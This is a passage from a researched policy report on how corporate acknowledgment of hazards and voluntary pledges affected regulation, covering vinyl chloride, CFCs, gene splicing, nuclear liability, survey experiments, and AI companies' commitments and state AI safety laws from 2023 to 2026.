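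On 22 January 1974 Goodrich told NIOSH that three Louisville workers had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer, and it told the press the next day. It still worded its acknowledgment cautiously. Kenney, a Goodrich vice president, wrote to customers in February that the company was calling vinyl chloride only a suspected cause. OSHA cut the exposure limit to 50 ppm on 5 April, 73 days after Goodrich's report, and issued a permanent limit of 1 ppm on 1 October.

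This was possible partly because the 1970 law that created OSHA let it impose a limit at once if workers faced "grave danger", and then gave it six months to write a permanent rule. That emergency power was hard to use without strong evidence. According to GAO, a court threw out OSHA's emergency rule on pesticides because the agency had not shown grave danger to farmworkers.

The rarity of the disease helped reveal the hazard. Angiosarcoma of the liver strikes only 20 to 30 Americans a year, and the part of the Louisville plant where the men had worked employed about 270 people. At the national rate, a group that size would see one case in roughly 30,000 years. If vinyl chloride had caused only extra lung cancers, Creech might never have noticed. Maltoni's rats had also developed the same rare tumor, so OSHA had matching animal evidence within weeks.

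Dow's 1961 paper publicly acknowledged that vinyl chloride caused harm, but 13 years passed before any federal limit was stricter than 500 ppm. Dow had evidence of harm only in animals, and there was no agency to report it to. The later secrecy about the rat studies probably caused a shorter delay. Maltoni presented early results at a conference in Bologna in April 1973 and regulators took no notice, so disclosing the studies earlier might have brought the limit forward by a year at most.

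Manufacturers conceded at OSHA's hearings that vinyl chloride caused cancer in people, but said they could not meet the new limit. A Hooker Chemical representative predicted at least 50,000 lost jobs, according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects such forecasts. Industry estimates ran as high as $90 billion and 2 million jobs. The companies sued and lost in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), where the Second Circuit described "a course of continued procrastination" and told them to have more faith in their own technology.

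Compliance cost at most $278 million. The $90 billion figure seems to have included the output that would be lost if plants closed. The estimate of about $1 billion from OSHA's own consultant is a fairer comparison, and it was still almost four times too high. *Vinyl Chloride* (Sass, Castleman and Wallinga, 2005) reports that nearly all American plants complied in under two years while sales grew. Within a year, manufacturers had a process for removing leftover gas from the plastic, which also improved production. The court had not foreseen this. Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975) reasonably complained that the judges had hardly examined whether the industry could comply.

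### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators, plastic foam and aerosol sprays. In 1974 two university chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published the first paper arguing that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if evidence showed a threat to health. Kehoe had made a similar promise for leaded gasoline and Philip Morris for cigarettes, but DuPont kept its promise, 13 years later.

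The promise did not prevent all regulation. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, but left refrigeration, foam and solvents alone. World output stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983, which made waiting look safe. DuPont later said in a position statement that ozone loss had been expected to be gradual, so it thought there was time to settle the science first. *Du Pont*, a critique by the campaign group Greenpeace, accuses the company of suspending its research on substitutes after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, because it expected no political pressure. Greenpeace was hostile to DuPont, but the motive is believable because substitutes cost more than CFCs, and few customers would have bought them without a rule restricting CFCs.

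In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing each spring. The next year DuPont announced that it supported worldwide production limits. According to Montague, the editor of an environmental newsletter, DuPont's spokesman cited the Antarctic loss and other recent findings. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It froze consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels, then required a 20% cut by 1994 and a further 30% by 1999. The Los Angeles Times article *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reports that the United States had asked for a 95% cut, and that developing countries got a ten-year exemption.

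Historians disagree about why DuPont changed its mind. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue mainly that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that an international rule offered DuPont a better market in substitutes. (This is James Maxwell, not the economist behind the forestalling model.) They also give weight to the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. An environmental group's lawsuit had by then forced the EPA to decide whether to restrict CFCs further. The United States made only about 30% of the world's supply, so a purely American rule would have burdened DuPont and spared its foreign competitors. In 1987, while supporting a treaty, DuPont told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

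The threat of US-only rules best explains why DuPont wanted a treaty in particular. Substitutes explain why it could accept one, but they don't explain the timing, since the company could have pursued them in 1980. The ozone hole probably explains why more regulation was coming. Rowland said "the hole changed everything" because it made governments believe there was a problem.

Events in early 1988 provide a cleaner test of whether the science influenced DuPont. On 22 February three senators challenged the company to honor its 1975 promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not justify ending production. Then a panel assembled by NASA reported on ozone loss, and on 24 March DuPont said it would phase out CFCs. Heckert called the report "important new information", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. DuPont's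 substitutes and its exposure to American rules can't have changed much in those three weeks. Smith (1998), who analyzed the company's CFC decisions from 1975 to 1995, concluded that it put shareholders first throughout. That may be right, but by 1988 the evidence was changing which decisions were in shareholders' interest.

DuPont's support did help the treaty. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that DuPont and its British competitor ICI played an important part in shaping governments' negotiating positions. Like BP in its 1997 speech, DuPont accepted a hazard and proposed the remedy that suited it. But the American government wanted much deeper cuts than the treaty required, so DuPont's change of mind seems to have reduced opposition to a treaty more than it created demand for one. The first international limits took effect in 1989, 15 years after Molina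 and Rowland's paper. Much of that delay came between 1980 and 1986, when DuPont still wanted more evidence before it would support limits.

### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to the DNA of another, and grow the result in bacteria. Nobody knew whether a harmless gut bacterium might become dangerous if it carried genes from a tumor virus. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had postponed one of his experiments for that reason. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, although no one had fallen ill and no legislator was asking for a law.

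Researchers largely kept to the pause. In February 1975 they met lawyers, officials and journalists at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and agreed on rules for resuming the work that matched safeguards to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary care, while riskier ones needed a sealed laboratory or bacteria too weak to survive outside it. An advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, first met right after the conference. The NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar principles in June 1976.

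The NIH guidelines fall between a voluntary standard and a binding rule. A university that ignored them could lose its NIH grants, but a private company without grants had no legal duty to follow them. The first ordinary law came from Cambridge, Massachusetts. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts that the city council debated a total ban at a heated televised meeting on the day the NIH published the guidelines. Harvard and MIT agreed to stop some of the work while a board of eight citizens studied it. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that Time's *Doomsday* described as only slightly stricter than the guidelines.

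None of the federal bills to regulate gene splicing passed, though a law had looked certain. Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford in 1976 to see that everyone, including industry, followed the guidelines. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills over the next few years, and one House subcommittee held 12 days of hearings between March and September 1977. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and legislators disagreed over whether a federal law should stop cities and states from setting stricter rules. Meanwhile, experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria were safer than people had feared.

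Some of this looks like forestalling, because researchers wrote the first draft of their own rules and those rules then became an argument against a statute. Grace's long case study of Asilomar lists the risk of future legislation among the circumstances surrounding the conference. But the early steps do not fit the forestalling model well. The scientists paused before any threat of a law had appeared, and they alarmed the public rather than calming it. In March 1977 a television interviewer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking out, given the threats of regulation that followed. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* quotes his answer that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do". The 1977 campaign against the bills aimed to prevent a law, but it came three years after the pause.

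The better test is whether the guidelines were enough for the danger, and they seem to have been. The NIH relaxed them over the following years as laboratories gained experience and no harm appeared. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, take the episode as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. This slightly overstates the case, because a government agency issued the guidelines and controlled the funding. Ethyl's halt in 1925 also led to a meeting of experts and recommended safeguards. But the Public Health Service then had no money to keep studying lead and no power over the company, while the NIH had both funding and power over the laboratories and could revise its guidelines as evidence came in.

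Industry was the weak point, because the failure of the bills left compliance with the guidelines voluntary for the gene-splicing companies, the first of which were starting up in 1976. Nothing went badly wrong, so the lack of binding rules did little damage, but it would have mattered a great deal if the original fears had been right.

### Nuclear power

The American nuclear industry acknowledged the risk of a serious accident before it had sold any electricity. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission. Power companies and reactor manufacturers then told Congress that they could not go ahead because they could not get enough insurance against a serious accident. Private insurers offered about $60 million per reactor, far more than they had offered any other industry. In March 1957 the commission published an estimate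 that the worst accident at a large reactor might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage.

Nuclear industry spokesmen said that a reactor disaster was very unlikely and that the industry could not afford one. They did not say that reactors were dangerous in ordinary use, so this was only a partial acknowledgment. Unlike the lead and opioid companies, however, they did not hide the worst outcome, because the industry had to describe it to get what it wanted.

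Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in July and August 1957 "with little controversy or discussion", according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*, and it became law on 2 September. Operators had to buy $60 million of private insurance, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The companies owed nothing above that total of $560 million, which was about 8% of the commission's worst-case estimate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses reactors, says in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that the cap helped to encourage private investment.

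The sums have since grown, and the industry has taken over the government's share. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), each plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country pays an equal part of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The whole pool totals more than $16 billion.

| | 1957 | 2025 |
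|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million per reactor | $500 million per site |
| Second layer | $500 million from the government | About $158 million from each large reactor |
| Total | $560 million | More than $16 billion |

The pool has been more than enough for American accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million. The pool would not have covered Fukushima, where compensation has already reached several times $16 billion.

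People have long argued over whether the act protects the public or the industry. A company that pays only part of the cost of a disaster has less reason to prevent one. The cap also removes much of the effect of strict liability in Polinsky and Shavell's model, where a company expects to pay for all the harm it causes. But without the act, victims of a bankrupt power company might get very little. Environmental Law Reporter (1987) noted that public interest groups backed the act for this reason, since private insurance alone would have provided at most $160 million at the time. The shared second layer also gives every operator a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants.

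The act left safety regulation in place. Reactors already needed a federal license and still do, which is why some proposals for licensing AI use nuclear power as a model. One weakness of the licensing was that, until 1975, the same commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

Nuclear power is the clearest case of a binding rule arriving before any harm to the public, but candor was not the main reason. The government had developed the technology for weapons, controlled the fuel and would not have let companies build reactors without permission. The industry's warning did produce the liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, within about three years, because the companies needed it to start. Congress wrote the act to last ten years but has extended it repeatedly, most recently in 2024. The American Nuclear Society says it now expires on 31 December 2065.

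## Surveys, experiments and statistics on voluntary action

Survey experiments can directly measure how much a company's conduct changes public demand for a law, which the case histories leave open. Most of these experiments study voluntary restraint rather than admissions of hazard, so they offer better evidence on whether voluntary action forestalls regulation than on whether candor hastens it.

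### Six issues and three audiences

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2018) tested whether modest voluntary steps by an industry lead people to give up on a stricter law. They surveyed activists, voters and government officials in the United States. The activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online climate petition. The voters were 1,708 adults a survey firm chose to resemble the population. The officials, 923 in 2015 and 608 in 2016, included mayors, legislators and agency staff.

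Each person read arguments for and against a strict law and said whether the government should adopt it. They then imagined that either all or half of the companies in the industry had voluntarily taken a small or large step, and answered again.

| Issue | Proposed law | Smaller step | Larger step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluefin tuna | Ban on sales | Stop fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | 40% |
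| Cars | At least 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | 40 miles per gallon | 50 miles per gallon |
| Genetically modified food | Ban | Labels from 2020 | Labels from 2014 |
| Neonic insecticides, which may kill bees | Ban | Free safety training for farmers | Training, and no sales for crops that attract bees |
| Plastic food and drink containers | Ban | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Wind turbines | Ban where birds are at risk | 25% fewer bird deaths | 60% fewer bird deaths |

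The next table gives the average fall in support for the law, on a scale from 0 to 100, after the first voluntary step people read about on each issue.

| Audience | All companies, larger step | All companies, smaller step | Half, larger step | Half, smaller step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 20 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Petition signers | 20 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Officials, 2015 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 1 |

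The smaller step had 60 to 75% of the effect of the larger one. Voters also became less supportive of a law when the whole industry acted, and they did not distinguish between small and large steps. An industry that wanted to avoid a law would therefore do best to get every company to agree to a modest step.

In the 2016 survey of officials, support fell by 4 points or less when between half and three quarters of the companies took part, by 8 points at 95%, and by 14 at 100%. On fuel efficiency, it fell by 6 points when 95% of carmakers took part and by 15 when all did. A single large company that refuses to join can therefore deprive the others of much of the benefit.

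Part of the gap between "all" and "half" comes from the survey design, because after the first step everyone read a second scenario with a different share of companies taking part. Audubon affiliates who had already read about an industry-wide step did not lower their support for regulation in response to a half-industry one, while those who read about the half-industry step first lowered theirs by 3 to 6 points. On the first issue, when people had nothing to compare, officials' support fell by 4 points if half the industry acted and by 9 if all of it did. People outside a survey rarely see the two side by side, so partial pledges may reduce support somewhat more in practice than the averages suggest. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that they saw the effect "only when nearly all companies" joined. In the published article, they wrote that it was strongest when all did,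 which fits the numbers better.

The "modest" steps that Malhotra and colleagues tested differed in how far they went beyond what was already in place. The smaller tuna step covered 20% of the fish's waters, when only 2 to 3% of the world's oceans were closed to tuna fishing. The smaller step on cars was barely above what federal rules already required carmakers to average by 2020.

Asking people the same question twice may prompt them to change their answer. To check for this, Malhotra and colleagues ran two more online experiments in 2018, with about 2,000 people each, in which some participants answered only once. The results were nearly the same. The low response rates are a bigger problem. Only 9% of the officials they emailed in 2015 completed the survey, and 6% in 2016. About three quarters or more of the respondents were local officials, who have no say over tuna imports or fuel economy.

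Respondents were also told to assume that the companies kept their promises. The forestalling model makes the same assumption, but someone reading about a real pledge has to decide whether to believe it.

### Pledges by a single company

Company action can also raise support for a law. In two studies of practices such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry, Dana and Nadler (2019, *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*) asked whether people would support a law requiring a practice that companies had already announced. They found that an announcement could increase support, and that the effect depended on a person's politics. Summarizing earlier research, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*) mention a moderate increase of this kind after commitments by individual firms, particularly among conservatives.

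Kim and colleagues then ran two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans in total. The first concerned Coca-Cola and bottle bills, which make shops refund a deposit on returned bottles. Some participants read about the company's pledges on plastic waste and others did not. Some also learned that Coca-Cola supported a bottle bill, or that it opposed one. The company has done both in different places, so neither position was invented. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. They improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola's morals and credibility, but did not lead them to give more weight to its view of the bill. Philip Morris's polling in 2001 had also found that a responsible stance improved the company's image. The Coca-Cola result suggests that a better image does not give a company much more influence over which laws the public wants.

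In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonics, an obscure subject on which the earlier work had found its largest fall in support. They described real efforts by Walmart, added praise from the environmental group Friends of the Earth, and gave everyone arguments against regulation so that nobody would feel awkward opposing it. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100, or by about 5 when they compared each person's answers before and after.

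Answers to the follow-up questions suggest that the change was so small because two effects mostly cancelled out. People who had read about Walmart's efforts thought the company less likely to oppose the rules, and people who thought this tended to support the rules more. But those who had read about the efforts also thought the problem was already being fixed, and people who thought that tended to support the rules less.

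They also repeated the industry-wide version of the neonics experiment and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the scenario, support fell by less than 2 points. This is the most awkward result for Malhotra and colleagues because the experiment used their own question and the issue on which they had found the strongest effect.

### When someone exposes a shallow pledge

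If a modest pledge reduces support for a law, exposing it as modest might bring the support back. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested this on 2,112 Swiss adults in late 2019. About half read about plastic packaging in shops, and the rest about carbon dioxide from cars. Within each half, one group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about the industry's voluntary efforts, such as retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by an amount equal to almost 5% of household plastic waste. A third read about those efforts and then a mock magazine article accusing the industry of greenwashing. The packaging article said that paper was no better for the environment than plastic.

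On a seven-point scale, the accusation lowered belief that the companies' measures worked by 0.68 points compared with the neutral text, and raised agreement that protecting the environment was not in the companies' interest by 0.48. But it did not detectably change support for a strict law or for compulsory public reports. Among people who had read the companies' claims, those who also read the accusation were 0.16 points more favorable to compulsory reports, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

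Kolcava offers several reasons. Support for a law on disposable products already averaged 5.1 out of 7 without any accusation, so it had little room to rise. The accusation also made people in the packaging group hold shoppers more responsible for the problem, which may have weakened their desire for the government to act. Right-leaning participants tended to become more favorable to regulation after reading the accusation, but they started from a lower level.

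A simpler reason is that the companies' claims had not significantly reduced support for regulation in the first place, so there was little to recover. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an accusation of greenwashing does not cause a surge in demand for new laws, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone exposes a pledge that had reduced that demand.

### Why the results differ

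The most important difference is probably the law people had to judge. Dana and Nadler asked about a law requiring what some companies were already doing, and those companies had shown that it was possible. Malhotra and colleagues asked about bans that went far beyond the voluntary step, so the step looked like a reasonable compromise. Goodrich's and DuPont's competitors could hardly have called an exposure limit or a phase-out impossible once a rival had managed it, but a voluntary label would not have shown that a ban was practical.

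It also matters how many companies act. A law is still the only way to reach Walmart's competitors when Walmart acts alone, but there are no laggards left to regulate once every company has acted.

People's starting opinions may explain much of the remaining variation in results. Pledges seem to reassure people who already wanted a law, lowering their support for it, and if anything to raise support among those who didn't. Malhotra and colleagues found the largest falls among environmental activists. In the Swiss experiment, support also dipped among left-leaning and environmentally minded participants who had read only the companies' claims. Averaged over a whole population, these opposite shifts leave a result near zero, like that of Kim and colleagues. Some of this is arithmetic, because a person who rates a law 90 out of 100 has more room to lower the rating than to raise it.

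Pledges could forestall regulation even if their average effect is near zero. In the forestalling model, the outcome depends on whether anyone organizes a campaign, and pledges seem to reassure the people most likely to organize one. Kim and colleagues sampled the general public and did not test activists separately, so their results do not contradict the fall of 12 to 20 points among activists. But that finding comes from one research team and rests on hypothetical pledges. Among ordinary voters, the evidence suggests a small effect that could go in either direction.

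### Toxic releases and the threat of a law

Pollution records, unlike surveys, can show what companies do under pressure. Maxwell and colleagues tested their model of how companies forestall regulation on US releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which federal law had required factories to disclose since 1987. According to the paper, releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation of the chemicals was in force.

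Maxwell and colleagues compared states, using membership of conservation groups per person as a measure of how likely a campaign for regulation was. Because heavy pollution might itself lead people to join such groups, they first estimated each state's membership from its other characteristics, then compared that estimate with its releases. States with higher expected membership had lower releases. Releases per dollar of output also became more alike across the country, except in Montana, where they did not fall. Maxwell and colleagues cautiously suggest that compulsory disclosure had made a campaign a realistic threat in nearly all the other states.

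This is the closest the statistics come to measuring the effect of an admission, though the law required these companies to disclose. Other things could have contributed to the national fall. The 17 chemicals appear to be those that the EPA targeted in its voluntary 33/50 program, which began in 1991. Governments were already phasing out two solvents on that list that damage the ozone layer. Congress had also told the EPA in 1990 to limit many toxic air pollutants. These national pressures don't explain why states with more conservationists did better, but those states may have differed in other ways, such as how strictly they enforced existing rules.

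Even at face value, the study supports only half of the forestalling model. It shows that companies cut pollution when a law seems more likely, but not that the cuts made a law less likely, because the passage of a law is not one of its outcomes.

### Whether self-regulation changes anything

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of conduct, is the most studied case of an industry policing itself. The industry's American trade association adopted it in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide subsidiary in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Members promised to follow good practice on pollution and safety, but at first faced no outside inspection and no explicit penalty for failing to. Maxwell and colleagues cite a 1990 report that Union Carbide had already used the program as a reason to refuse stricter measures.

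*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with nonmembers, using toxic release data from 1987 to 1996 and adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than nonmembers. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used data up to 2001 to estimate that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted air pollution than similar plants outside the program.

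Two teams using different methods found no sign of the improvement that Responsible Care promised, though neither study can rule out that the companies that joined would have done badly anyway. If the program had forestalled a law, the public would have got nothing in return. It probably forestalled little regulation, since the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act required chemical plants to plan for accidental releases and created a federal board to investigate them.

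Self-regulation sometimes works. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which of those that had promised to police themselves went on to comply better. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or already had a poor record.

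The finding about threats is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of the law makes voluntary action worthwhile. Companies that volunteer only to escape a penalty seem to do the minimum. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. The facilities they studied already faced binding rules and inspections, but the makers of leaded gasoline and PFAS did not when they made their promises.

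### Comparisons across industries

Other researchers have looked for patterns across many hazards. The European Environment Agency's two *Late lessons* volumes, from 2001 and 2013, contain more than 30 case studies. In these cases, years or decades repeatedly passed between a credible warning and effective action.

Jenny White and Lisa Bero's *Corporate Manipulation of Research* (2010) found that companies used similar methods in five industries: tobacco, pharmaceuticals, lead, vinyl chloride, and those that expose workers to lung-scarring silica dust. The companies funded and published favorable research, suppressed unfavorable results and attacked critics' work. They also tried to change scientific standards and took their case directly to officials and the public.

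The similarity between the industries is unlikely to be a coincidence, since some experts, such as Kehoe, worked for more than one of them. But White and Bero relied heavily on documents disclosed in lawsuits, and their comparison includes no industry that admitted its hazard early. The comparison can show how companies hid hazards, but not how much sooner a rule would have come if they had been honest.

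An invented example shows how little a collection of late-regulation cases can reveal. Suppose 100 industries discover a hazard and 80 hide it. If hiding makes no difference and half of all the industries are regulated late, the late cases will include 40 that hid the hazard and 10 that admitted it, so 80% will involve hiding. If hiding instead doubles the risk of late regulation, from 30% to 60%, the late cases will include 48 that hid the hazard and 6 that admitted it, so 89% will involve hiding. In a collection of 30 late cases, that is a difference of about three. A historian who did not know how many industries hide hazards in general could not tell which scenario was true.

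To do better, researchers would need a list of hazards chosen without regard to what happened next, such as every chemical for which companies sent the EPA evidence of substantial risk in a given year. They could then record what each company disclosed and when a rule followed.

### Warnings about AI

Experiments have begun to test the effects of warnings about AI. Critics of AI companies argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. If so, admitting a distant hazard would be a form of partial acknowledgment that draws attention away from a present one.

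*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. In all the groups, people were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

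The samples are large and the result is clear, so the simplest version of the distraction argument is probably wrong, at least for the public. Legislators could still be distracted, because their time is limited and work on one bill may displace work on another. Hoes and Gilardi varied what the headlines warned about but not who gave the warning, so their experiments can't show whether people take a warning more seriously when it comes from a company that sells the product. They also measured concern rather than support for a law, and the Swiss experiment shows that attitudes can change without policy preferences changing.

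### From opinion to enacted law

Kolcava divides the path from company conduct to regulation into two steps. People must first change their minds about what the government should do, and the government must then act on that change. Nearly all of the experiments test only the first step, and they don't include advertising by opponents.

Shifts in public opinion often fail to change the law. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to US policy between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the views of the affluent and of organized interest groups, they reported in 2014 that the views of average citizens had almost no independent influence on what became law. Critics have replied that average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Both sides would agree that a change of a few points in a national survey rarely decides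 whether a bill passes.

Public opinion affects the law more directly in a referendum. *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment held shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. The researchers offered some participants the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund, to test whether acting privately would make them less interested in the law. The offer did not reduce their political donations or their intention to vote for the law, and may have increased them slightly. A repeat in Britain gave similar results. The experiment concerned people's own actions rather than a company's, but unlike the pledge experiments, it used a real law and real money.

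Malhotra and colleagues came closer than most to testing the second step because they surveyed officials, but a mayor's answer about a ban on plastic containers is very different from a vote in Congress after months of lobbying. Kim and colleagues note that their experiments did not test whether voluntary efforts could make companies more credible when they lobby regulators directly, or lead campaigners to press companies instead of legislatures. The first possibility has historical support, since Cumming accepted the lead industry's assurances in 1925 and British ministers long relied on agreements with tobacco companies.

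## What AI companies have said and what rules followed, 2023 to 2026

The AI industry offers evidence of how governments respond when real companies warn about their own products, which survey experiments can't show, but the record covers only three and a half years. On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. California's safety duties for the largest developers took effect 31 months later. Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026.

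### Promises made in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, published a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no remedy, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and one of the signatories, had suggested one to a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier. He said a new agency should license the most capable models and withdraw licenses from developers that broke its standards. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline of a licensing law that September, but it never came to a vote. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

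The White House began with voluntary standards, announcing eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on 21 July 2023. The companies' promises included having independent experts help test their models before release, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) from theft, and publishing what their models could and couldn't do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024, and none of the 16 faced a penalty for breaking a promise.

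In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies using only what each had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security measures, but a promise that nobody can check is a weak substitute for a rule.

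OpenAI separately promised that month to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured on research into controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible for that research in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

The commitments did not at first prevent a binding rule, perhaps because President Biden's officials had presented them as a first step toward rules. In October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the reporting requirement, which lasted about a year, until President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

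### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required much more than reporting. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

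OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that Congress should regulate frontier AI instead of the states. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, supported it. In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to move away from enforcement before harm had happened and to drop a planned state agency. Legislators made some of the changes, and in August Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain and did not endorse it. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, saying that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

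Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, which led to the California report by Bommasani and colleagues. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was less demanding. It required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before passing the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

New York followed a similar course. The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law.

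| Measure | Main requirement | Anthropic | OpenAI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plans, audits and no release of unreasonably dangerous models | Cautiously favorable after amendments | Opposed | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Endorsed before passage | Asked the state to accept compliance with European or federal standards instead | In force since January 2026 |
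| RAISE Act, New York | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Welcomed once signed | Welcomed once signed | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Detailed steps for complying with the AI Act | Signed | Signed | Enforceable since August 2026 |

In both states, a bill that would have kept dangerous models off the market became a requirement to publish safety plans. Anthropic moved toward stricter rules. In 2024 it wanted California to rely mainly on penalties after a disaster, but in June 2026 Amodei asked for the government to have the power to stop a release beforehand. He said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could tell exactly how the risks would appear or how to test for them, so early rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He presented transparency laws as a way to gather evidence for stricter ones. His account of the uncertainty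 at the time is reasonable, although SB 1047's audits would also have produced such evidence.

Outside audits remain in dispute. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals to require them in several states, including Massachusetts. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported the accusation and OpenAI's reply that it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. The reply does not address what OpenAI did in Massachusetts. Bores is a critic of the company, but SB 53 did lose its audit provision, which is the kind of outcome he says OpenAI sought.

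### From company policy to legal duty

The idea of a safety framework came from the companies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, listing the dangerous abilities that would require it to strengthen its safeguards before going further. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

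SB 53 made this practice mandatory for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

California's law lists the subjects a framework must address but lets the developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards. A company may also loosen its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. This fits the prediction that when companies shape the agenda, rules will require little more than the companies already do. But the law makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly. In the forestalling model, voluntary restraint works only if a company can't easily undo it, and the law partly meets that condition.

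### Europe's rules and the length of the lag

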